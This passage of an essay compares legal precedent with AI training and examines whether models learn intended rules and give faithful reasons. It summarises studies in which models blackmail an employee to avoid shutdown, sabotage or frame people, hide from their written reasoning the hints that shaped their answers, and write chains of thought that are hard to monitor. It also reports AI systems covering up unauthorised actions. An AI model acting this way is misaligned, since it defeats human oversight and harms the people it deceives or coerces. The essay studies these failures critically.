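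The training data again explain the failure. Of the 912 possible cases with no duty to pay, only 16 lack imputability alone. A training set of 500 cases, half of them without a duty, would contain about four of these. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered all the possibilities, learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly, but Steging and colleagues point out that a simple lookup table would then do just as well.

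The test results can guide a repair. In the welfare experiment, the researchers trained new networks on data in which each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition, so a network that ignored any condition would misclassify some claimants. With 2,400 of these cases, a network with one hidden layer scored about 86% on each dedicated test. With 50,000, it scored 98.5% on age and 97.2% on distance, and its ordinary accuracy was still 99.6%.

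Retraining had worked less well in 1993. Bench-Capon's retrained networks did respond to age, but they placed the pension age at about 45 for women and 50 for men. Tests on only 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds would not have revealed this error.

The checker must already know the right rule, which is a serious limitation. Bench-Capon knew the six conditions because he had written them. Someone who trains a program on precedents to discover the law has no such list, and lawyers may disagree about what should be on one. The tests also reveal only the errors that somebody thinks to look for. A network might have learned to refuse claimants because of one of the 52 irrelevant facts, and a test about pension age might not reveal this.

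I think the method is most useful for vague standards such as "reasonable care", because a checker who can write down the whole rule may have little reason to train a network instead of programming the rule directly. A lawyer who cannot define reasonable care may still be able to write two cases that differ in one fact and say confidently that they should be decided differently.

### Predicting a court is not the same as judging

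Dedicated tests assume a correct answer to compare with. Bench-Capon has since argued that success in law is not statistical, which makes court decisions unlike most of the things programs learn to predict. One of his examples was the program described in *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras and colleagues, 2016). In 79% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the court had found a violation, an impressive result at the time.

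Bench-Capon argues that a judge who makes a new rule cannot misclassify the case in which it is made, because the judge has the authority to decide that case. The rule succeeds if other lawyers come to accept it and it survives any appeal, which requires a convincing justification. The percentage of correct predictions does not measure this kind of success. He adds that nobody would knowingly adopt a system that decided one case in five wrongly.

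Bench-Capon's other objections concern what a program can learn from past decisions. Courts sometimes change a rule to deal with new circumstances, and a program fitted to old decisions will tend to keep applying the old rule. Past decisions can also be wrong. Bench-Capon cites a British parliamentary report that gave an error rate of 50% for decisions on Disability Living Allowance, a benefit for disabled people. A program that predicted such decisions accurately would reproduce their mistakes.

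He was also unimpressed by the explanations that Aletras and colleagues could offer, which were lists of frequent words. One list that pointed towards a violation of the right to a fair trial began with "court, applicant, article, judgment, case".

People who build these predictors reply that they never meant them to judge. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, including Aletras, say they do not aim to build a "'robot' lawyer or judge". They want to help applicants work out which rights to invoke and help judges find the important facts more quickly.

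This is a good answer about forecasting. A lawyer deciding whether to settle may only want to know the odds, and 79% could be useful. But it does not answer Bench-Capon's main point, because it gives nobody a reason to treat the prediction as a decision.

Even for forecasting, the labels are less reliable than they look. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked an earlier collection of European Court of Human Rights cases that researchers had used for prediction. In its training set, 3,549 cases were labelled "no violation", but the label was correct for only 652. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation.

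An accurate label can also leave open what the final legal answer would have been. Panels of seven judges, called Chambers, decide most of the court's cases, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which may disagree. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) examined what happens when the aim is to predict the Grand Chamber's decisions. Nobody knows how it would have decided the thousands of cases it never heard, so a developer has to make an assumption about them.

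The researchers compared nine ways of handling those cases, using a score on which 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Models trained on the Chambers' decisions as they stood scored about −5 on Grand Chamber cases and 14 on Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber decisions scored about 19 on Grand Chamber cases and 0 on Chamber cases. These results suggest that a developer's choice of labels can change what a model learns, but they don't show which method is best, because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and the scores varied a lot between runs.

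### Highlighted text is not a reason

Even if labels don't reveal the rule, the program may be able to show which parts of a case it used. Rationale extraction tries to do this by picking out pieces of the input text and offering them as the explanation for a prediction.

Chalkidis and colleagues built the selection into the program. One part gives each paragraph of a case's facts a score between 0 and 1. The program discards every paragraph that scores 0.5 or less, and another part makes the prediction from the rest, so a reader knows exactly which paragraphs the prediction depends on. During training, a penalty pushes the program towards selecting a chosen share of the paragraphs, so that it cannot keep them all.

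Namazov and colleagues studied MaRC and ISR, two methods that highlight text to explain a trained classifier's predictions. They first measured how much the highlighted text influenced the prediction. Highlights are sufficient if the classifier remains confident when it receives only them, and comprehensive if its confidence drops when they are removed. MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen text. ISR did well on comprehensiveness, at 0.62, but barely beat random text on sufficiency.

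A legal expert then read the highlights from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that result and whether they were enough to reach it. The highlights from ISR failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC failed on both in seven. Many of the highlights were fragments such as "family . 12 . on 15". A second expert had chosen passages from the same cases by hand, mostly whole paragraphs that told a connected story.

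Ten cases assessed by one expert are limited evidence. Part of the problem is also easy to fix, because a method that selects whole paragraphs, as Chalkidis and colleagues' does, would at least produce readable text.

Even a readable highlight shows only which passage influenced the result, whereas a reason also has to include why the passage matters and how far the point extends. Bench-Capon's retrained networks would presumably highlight a claimant's age, but so would a network that had learned the correct pension age. Highlighting the dark glass in *Donoghue* would not show whether the rule covers a sealed tin. Many rules could connect the highlighted fact to the result, so somebody still has to supply the rule.

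### Do larger models find the intended rule?

The networks in the welfare experiment were tiny and had no prior training. A large language model has been trained on text about pensions and hospitals, so it might identify age as relevant after very few cases. Researchers testing whether such models can work out a rule from examples therefore tend to use invented rules, and they often ask the model to state the rule as well as apply it. Most of these experiments put the examples in the model's input and leave its weights unchanged, so they don't directly test training on labels.

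In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 sets of coloured shapes and told it which ones were "wudsy", a made-up word with a hidden meaning such as "blue or small". For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 labelled 93.4% of the later shapes correctly, about as well as people did. But the final rule it stated was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of these rules. In one case the true rule was "circle and blue", and GPT-4 answered "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the examples it had seen. The human participants gave no usable statements of their rules for comparison, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

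*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared rules stated by people with rules stated by a model. In each puzzle, the solver studies a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule behind the change, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model solved about as many puzzles as people did when it received the grids as numbers. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or was not the one the puzzle's designers intended, compared with about 7% for people.

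One puzzle asked for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4, another of the models tested, looked for the least common colour codes and returned the second smallest number. This gave the correct answer but would fail if somebody renumbered the colours. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers were impossible to classify.

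Learning an unintended rule that fits all the examples is not exactly a mistake, since the examples allow it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using examples that were sufficient to identify the rule. In its text game, a player reads about earlier adventures and must work out, for instance, which weapon defeats which kind of guardian. People beat the strongest model by 13% on average at acting on the rule and by 30% at stating it. The study had only seven human participants, and the models included smaller versions such as GPT-5.4-mini.

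Models do better if they look for evidence against their own guesses. In the *FALSIFYBENCH* game (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a model sees three things that fit a hidden rule and proposes further examples to test. If the rule is "animals" and all three are vertebrates, proposing more vertebrates will never show that "vertebrates" is too narrow, but proposing insects will. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, and models that mostly proposed examples fitting their current guess did much worse. This works like a dedicated test, except that the learner designs it. A program trained on past judgments cannot design its own tests, because its cases are the disputes people happened to bring to court.

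More encouragingly, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that, on two sets of tasks combining pictures and text, models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. So finding the right rule seems to help, though a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has found it.

When models cannot find the rule, they may choose the most common one instead. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), models had to infer grammatical features of a language from examples. When they could not rely on prior knowledge of the language, they tended to choose the pattern found in most languages.

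Something similar may happen in law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It predicted 77% to 82% of the results correctly, depending on the instructions, but answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%. Law students' ratings of how thoroughly the model had reasoned had almost no correlation with whether its prediction was right. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that the model relied on the usual outcome.

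Developers have since released stronger models than these, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date. But even a stronger model could not tell from the examples which rule the designer of Gao and colleagues' number puzzle meant, because both rules fit every example. When Gao and colleagues gave the model an additional training signal, a written statement that only the first number matters, it followed the intended rule in 96.3% of tests.

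## Supplying reasons to a model along with the outcomes

One written sentence settled Gao and colleagues' number puzzle because it excluded a rule that fit every example. Chatbot developers use the same idea on a larger scale. They write down what they want, and sometimes why, and then need a way to make that text affect the model's decisions.

### Principles as graders and as training text

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles in place of many human ratings. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle drawn from a list, and rewrites it. The developers then finetune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads two answers together with a principle and picks the better one. The developers train a reward model on these choices, then use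 reinforcement learning to make the finetuned model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the earlier question about a painkiller, suppose the principle is to choose the less harmful answer. The grading model may choose answer A because it sends the user to a pharmacist. We know more about this choice than about an anonymous rater's, since we know which principle the grader received. But the reward model again learns only from the preference label, which doesn't include the principle that influenced it.

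The finetuning data also leave out the written criticisms and contain only the rewritten answers. Bai and colleagues tried asking for a rewrite without a criticism, and with large models the results were about equally harmless. They also found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. So a method that looks like learning from reasons may depend little on the reasons the model writes.

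The method's great advantage is its low cost, since a developer who changes a principle can relabel a whole dataset without hiring anyone. But people then oversee the chatbot only through another model, which Caputo calls "alignment by proxy".

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, trains a model to reason from a written policy. A model first receives a request with the relevant part of the policy, and writes a chain of thought applying it before answering. Another model filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the inputs and finetune the model on the remaining examples, so it has to recall the policy. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the grader is given the policy and the answer but not the chain of thought, which Guan and colleagues withheld to avoid rewarding deceptive reasoning.

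If asked about the painkiller, such a model might recall a clause on medical information, work out that it permits standard doses, and answer. This resembles a judge applying a statute, and the reasoning comes early enough to affect the answer. But a clause doesn't have to include its purpose. A model that has learned "don't give doses above the maximum on the label" still has to guess that purpose when a hospital doctor asks.

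### Teaching why a norm holds

Anthropic has moved towards explaining its norms. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution for its chatbot Claude relied on explicit principles and guardrails instead of judgement about particular situations. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the new constitution, a 20,000-word document that the company uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, presents it partly as an attempt to help Claude understand "the reasons we shape Claude in the ways we do".

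Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations work better than examples of good behaviour. They used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him into stopping the shutdown. In others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

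The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions telling the model, for example, to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved well in these transcripts too, but it discussed its values more. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

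In their most efficient dataset, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why engineers and managers should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

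| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, selected for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model trained on advice also misbehaved less on a separate automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas similar to the test. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The networks in the welfare-benefit experiment had a similar weakness, since they did well on familiar cases without learning the whole rule.

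Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". Their results only partly support this, because the weaker dataset also contained reasons. In one of its transcripts, the model refuses to sabotage a rival and explains that doing so would compromise its integrity. The extra instructions produced more reasoning, but they also encouraged openness, caution and deference to humans, any of which might reduce blackmail.

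The same question applies to the advice dataset. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, but a rewrite can change the advice as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice fixed and vary only the reasons.

Another possible explanation comes from *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of a Gemini model that had learned by imitating another model's responses and had picked up a tendency to blackmail in the same scenario. Having a different model write the responses to certain small sets of prompts removed the tendency, but deleting those prompts did not. The responses evidently transmit more than the decisions they contain. Kutasov and colleagues'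 extra instructions in effect changed the writer, so some of the improvement may have come from the new writer's general manner rather than its arguments.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well, all written by Claude. A large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. (This experiment started from a different model, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table.) In a further experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

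A model could memorise a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared many experimental models and found that those that recalled the document better also blackmailed less. That is encouraging, though training on more text could have improved both. They also found that the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this, which suggests that it had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character.

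Anthropic has other evidence that such knowledge helps. In Model Spec Midtraining, a study summarised on its *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching models the content of their specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

A more recent post from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

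The two posts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training generalise better than others on particular tests. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now old models, and they warn that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable. Lindsey describes the results of alignment training more broadly. A developer can reasonably prefer explanations to bare demonstrations, but should not assume that a model trained on explanations will apply the norm in a new setting.

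### Deciding by past cases

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it past cases when it decides a new one. Feng and colleagues' *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed a way to collect those cases. Researchers gather real questions that people might ask an AI, experts identify the features that matter, a language model generates variations, and members of the public judge them. For the painkiller question, the experts might pick out the user's age and any mention of self-harm, and the public would judge versions that differ in those features.

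Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a related method on two tasks. In the first, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. In the second, 60 paid participants rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group of these participants had only seen toxic content, while the other had also been targets of it. A language model also did both tasks.

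The method has three steps:

1. A search program finds the 15 past cases whose wording is most similar to the new one.
2. The person or model marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. A program derives the decision from the outcomes of the cases marked as precedents.

In the comparison condition, people and models worked from written rules, such as the community's guidelines. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as correct if it matched the one the community or group had actually made. The precedents improved accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

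| Group | People | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had seen toxic content only | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but the samples were small. A strict correction for testing five groups would require a p-value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. Three of the language model's gains meet that standard, while the best human gain is at the threshold. Chen and Zhang suggest that AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they have behaved badly, differed because its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments.

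The precedents also had an advantage over the rules because they came from the same people whose decisions counted as correct, so they could reflect habits that nobody had written down. This is useful for a moderator who wants to follow the community's practice. But the experiment measures how well a method predicts that practice, so a method could score well by predicting decisions that are consistently unfair.

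Another comparison tested whether it mattered that the precedents were binding. After selecting precedents, the human participants gave their own decisions, which could depart from them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on rules, except in AmItheAsshole, where they were 20 points better. So in most groups, people seem to have been better at recognising similar cases than at deciding what to do about them. The researchers could not run this comparison on the language model because the full set of precedents would not fit in its input.

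These precedents bind more weakly than a court's. A participant could set aside any of them by marking it as not applicable, without identifying a relevant difference. To save labour, Chen and Zhang asked only whether a case was a good precedent, "not why it is so". The past cases also had no opinions attached. A Reddit user whose comment was removed could see which cases counted against it, and could complain if the program had ignored the same cases the day before. But the user would not know which similarity had decided the outcome.

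### Correcting an agent with a reason

Baum and colleagues' *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) makes the reason part of the program that chooses the action, an approach Dargasz developed further in 2025. The approach starts with a reinforcement learning agent, which normally receives a number as feedback. A delivery robot that passes a drowning person and receives a score of −10 might learn to rescue people, or it might learn to avoid rivers.

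In the alternative design, a human "moral judge" tells the robot what it should have done and why, for example, "you should have attempted a rescue, because someone was drowning". The program stores this as a rule linking the fact to the action. Reasons can conflict. If the robot can reach the drowning person only by pushing past someone on a narrow bridge, it also has a reason to wait. If it waits and the judge objects, the program ranks the reason to rescue above the reason to wait.

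Before each action, the program works out which reasons apply and which of them are outranked, using a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. It then blocks the actions that conflict with the remaining reasons, and the robot chooses among the others as usual. Someone who deletes the rule about drowning can therefore predict how the robot's options will change. A language model contains no comparable written rule that a developer could delete.

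To get this clarity, somebody has to give the program a way to detect that a person is drowning, but in a case like *Donoghue*, much of the dispute was about how to describe the facts. The demonstrations also take place in small simulated worlds. The program does not assess the judge's reasons, so it would learn bad ones just as readily.

### Is training data a kind of precedent?

Caputo's essay compares these methods with law. It pairs Constitutional AI with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should use moral principles to choose among the rulings that fit past cases. It pairs case-based methods with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who emphasised analogies between cases and people's ability to agree on a result without agreeing on a theory.

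According to Caputo, rules and cases depend on each other. H.L.A. Hart's well-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which needs examples to show what counts as a vehicle. A collection of cases, in turn, needs some principle to show which similarities matter. Caputo therefore proposes that AI should help to draft rules along with cases illustrating them, and that people should respond to both. The model would then learn what makes cases alike as well as which cases are alike. In legal terms, it would be learning something close to a ratio. (Since writing the essay, Caputo has begun working with the researchers behind *Case Repositories* and *Case Law Grounding*.)

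The proposal is sensible, but the comparison between training data and precedent that motivates it is weaker. A precedent can oblige a judge to reach a decision the judge thinks is wrong, whereas training changes what the model is inclined to do. If the model later behaves differently from its training examples, the training has failed to produce the intended behaviour, but the model has not disobeyed an example.

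Precedents are also public and identifiable. Mr Merritt could rely on *Balfour*, and the court had to explain why it did not help him. Nobody can rely on a particular training conversation, because users rarely see the data and even developers struggle to trace a behaviour to its source. Engels and Nanda could change a model's behaviour by replacing certain responses, but could not identify which data points or features were responsible.

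So training data resemble precedents in their influence but lack their authority. Some of the methods do, however, give a later reader something to cite against the system:

| Method | What a reader can cite | What the reader still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional AI | The list of principles | The principle that decided this answer |
| Deliberative alignment | The policy, and any clause named in the chain of thought | Proof that the clause affected the answer |
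| Explanatory documents | The published constitution | The passage that decided this answer |
| Case law grounding | The cases marked as precedents | The reason they apply |
| Reason-sensitive agents | The stored reason and its rank | A reason for accepting that ranking |

A published constitution is useful in much the same way as a statute. If Claude deceives a user, the user can point to its passages on honesty. But Claude's answers add nothing to the document. If Claude gives one user a good reason for an exception, the next user cannot rely on it, whereas a litigant could rely on the ratio of an earlier case.

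The reason-sensitive agent comes closest to providing a citable reason, because its stored reasons control its later actions. But those reasons come from the human who corrects it, and the agent never gives a new one.

### Learning to write good reasons

The main danger in training on reasons is that the model also learns to write them. Suppose a training example contains a case *c*, a written reason *r* and then a decision *d*. The standard training penalty has two parts:

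−log P(*r*, *d* | *c*) = −log P(*r* | *c*) − log P(*d* | *c*, *r*)

The model reduces the first part by writing reasons like those in the data. If the reason takes 300 words and the decision takes one, nearly all the words the model learns to produce belong to the reason.

The model reduces the second part of the penalty by making the right decision after that reason. It can do this by relying on the reason or on the case alone. If every good reason in the data comes with a good decision, the penalty is the same either way. This is the same problem as in the number puzzle, except that one of the rules now makes the written reason irrelevant.

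Kutasov and colleagues published examples of reasoning from before and after training. A typical model that chose blackmail wrote that its decommissioning would prevent it from serving American interests, its assigned goal. After training on ethical advice, a model worked through five options, called blackmail a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the shutdown. The second argument is far better, but a model that had learned only to write in this style could have produced it too. The evidence that training worked is that the model stopped blackmailing people in the test.

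The crude reasoning revealed the model's plan to anyone monitoring it. Training that improves the prose without changing the behaviour removes that warning. Deliberative alignment reduces this risk by hiding the chain of thought from the grader during reinforcement learning, but its earlier finetuning stage still trains the model to imitate approved reasoning.

Newer models may also depend less on their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reasons a model writes could therefore become more persuasive while having less effect on its decisions. A developer who trains on reasons should judge the training by the model's decisions in unfamiliar situations, not by how well the model explains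 them.

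## Testing whether a model's stated reason drove its decision

A model's decisions in new situations can also show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

### Changing the reason and running the model again

Suppose a model refuses someone the hospital-visiting benefit from the 1993 experiment, and explains that she has £4,000 in capital when the limit is £3,000. A tester can check this explanation in four steps:

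1. Work out what the explanation predicts. If the claimant meets all the other conditions, the model should approve her claim once her capital falls to £2,000.
2. Change the capital to £2,000, leave every other fact alone, and run the model again. Language models pick their words partly at random, so it is best to do this many times.
3. Make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question, and run the model just as often.
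4. Compare the results. If the decision changes much more often in step 2 than in step 3, it probably depended on her capital.

The tester can also look for influences that the explanation leaves out. If the model approves the claim when only the claimant's surname changes, her capital was at most part of the reason for the refusal.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, proposes much the same test. The tester changes the factor described as decisive in the chain of thought, then checks whether the decisions before and after the change both fit the stated reasoning.

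*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example with a clear result. The model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number. It wrote that the function, given the inputs 10 and 2, returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The script called the inputs "max" and "min", which is misleading because the function doesn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names were almost certainly the cause.

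Testers can change the input, as in this example. They can also edit the chain of thought, or examine the numbers inside the model while it works.

### Hints that the model does not mention

The best-known experiments add a hint to the input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early one by Turpin and colleagues from 2023. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answers were always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B for a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for B but never mentioned its position.

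The critical essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this result rules out the simplest picture of chain of thought, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The prompt now contained a suggested answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another study from the same year found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. Training a model to reason at length seems to make it mention hints more often, but the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the rate also depends heavily on the test.

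The result of such a test depends partly on where the hint appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains hints about the user's politics. In some versions, the user's message summarised these views. In others, the model had to infer them from raw material such as emails, or received the information from a software tool instead of the user.

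Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when it had to infer the views. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The researchers also measured the share of all prompts containing these clues on which a model followed the user's views without recording a decision to do so. Every model did this more often when the information came from a tool, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points.

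This matters for legal systems, which will often get their case files through tools. Gema and colleagues measured what the models disclosed, but did not test whether the written reasoning caused the answers.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) wrote *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* in reply to the first version of Barez and colleagues' *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025). They object that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They repeated the hint test on three small models, where it classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful, and then ran other tests on those explanations.

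In one test, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, this changed Llama 3.2 3B's answer in about 20% to 40% of the supposedly unfaithful cases. In a second test, they trained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could examine contained a step that mattered to the answer. The other two models did worse on at least one of these tests, but the results show that different methods can give conflicting results for the same text.

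Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference. They take the Gemma result as evidence that many explanations are merely incomplete. But if the attempts are independent, a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each one is enough to reach about 90% over 16 attempts. Someone who receives a single explanation will usually not learn about the hint.

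They found that a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. A model might read that a professor favours C, write several arguments for C, and then choose C partly because of those arguments. A reader would still not know why the model argued for C.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. They expect an explanation to include every causally important factor, though not every step inside the model. That seems the right standard for a decision about somebody's rights, since a claimant who lost because of her surname gains little from an explanation that mentions only her capital, even if her capital also played a part.

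### Editing the written reasoning

The second method changes the chain of thought but keeps the question the same. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists three edits that Lanham and colleagues made in 2023: cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, and paraphrasing it. If the model gives the same answer after half its reasoning is removed, the answer probably didn't depend on that half.

This is close to Wambaugh's test for the ratio, and it has the same weakness when more than one ground supports the result. A language model often has several ways to reach an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explained why the square root of 144 is 12. When they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12. The model may not have used the step at all, or it may have used it the first time and retrieved a memorized answer the second time.

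The difficulty of the question also affects the result. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that Lanham and colleagues found a mid-sized model depended on its written reasoning more than both smaller and larger models in the same family. A plausible explanation is that the largest models could answer many of the questions without written reasoning. A low score might then mean only that the model found the questions easy.

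Even when an edit changes the answer, it may have done so only by disrupting the model's processing. A chain of thought with a missing step or an obvious error may be unlike anything the model would write.

Sometimes a careful reader can find a mismatch without an experiment. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without comment. The correct length must have come from something other than the written calculation.

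### Looking inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates as it works. Researchers who can read these activations may be able to see what information the model is using.

Barez and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic. In the first, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a normal calculation, but its activations showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to 4. In the second, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a table of remembered sums. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

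These cases are convincing, but doing the same for an arbitrary decision is hard. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations. A separate AI system saw what the model had written and a proposed change to its prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. One tool did so for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

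The tools worked better in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide something. Ordinary behaviour seems harder to explain. For now, changing the input is usually the most practical method, because anyone who can run the model can do it.

### An example with thirty cases

A language model may change its decision after a trivial change in wording, so a tester needs to know how often this happens before treating a changed decision as evidence about the stated reason.

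Imagine that a letting agency uses a model to decide whether landlords can keep tenants' deposits. The model always cites a clause of the tenancy agreement. A tester chooses thirty disputes about clause 7, which covers damage. For each one, a lawyer confirms that the answer should be different under clause 12, which covers unpaid rent. The tester runs the model on the original question, on the same question with clause 12 in place of clause 7, and on a reworded version of the original. The results are:

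| | Rewording changes the decision | Rewording does not change it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New clause changes the decision | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| New clause does not change it | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The new clause changes the decision in 15 of the 30 cases (50%), while rewording changes it in 5 (about 17%). The tester can attribute the difference, about 33 percentage points, to the clause.

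Subtraction is slightly too harsh on the model, because some of the cases that depend on the clause might also have changed by chance. Suppose that the clause determines the decision in a share *d* of the cases, and that the others change at the rewording rate. Then:

0.50 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.17

This gives a *d* of about 0.40. On either calculation, in more than half of the cases the clause the model cited did not determine the decision, although the lawyer thought it should have in all of them.

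The estimate is also imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 33-point difference runs from about 12 to 55 points, so the tester can be fairly sure that the clause matters but not how much it matters. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases.

### Swapping the legal authority

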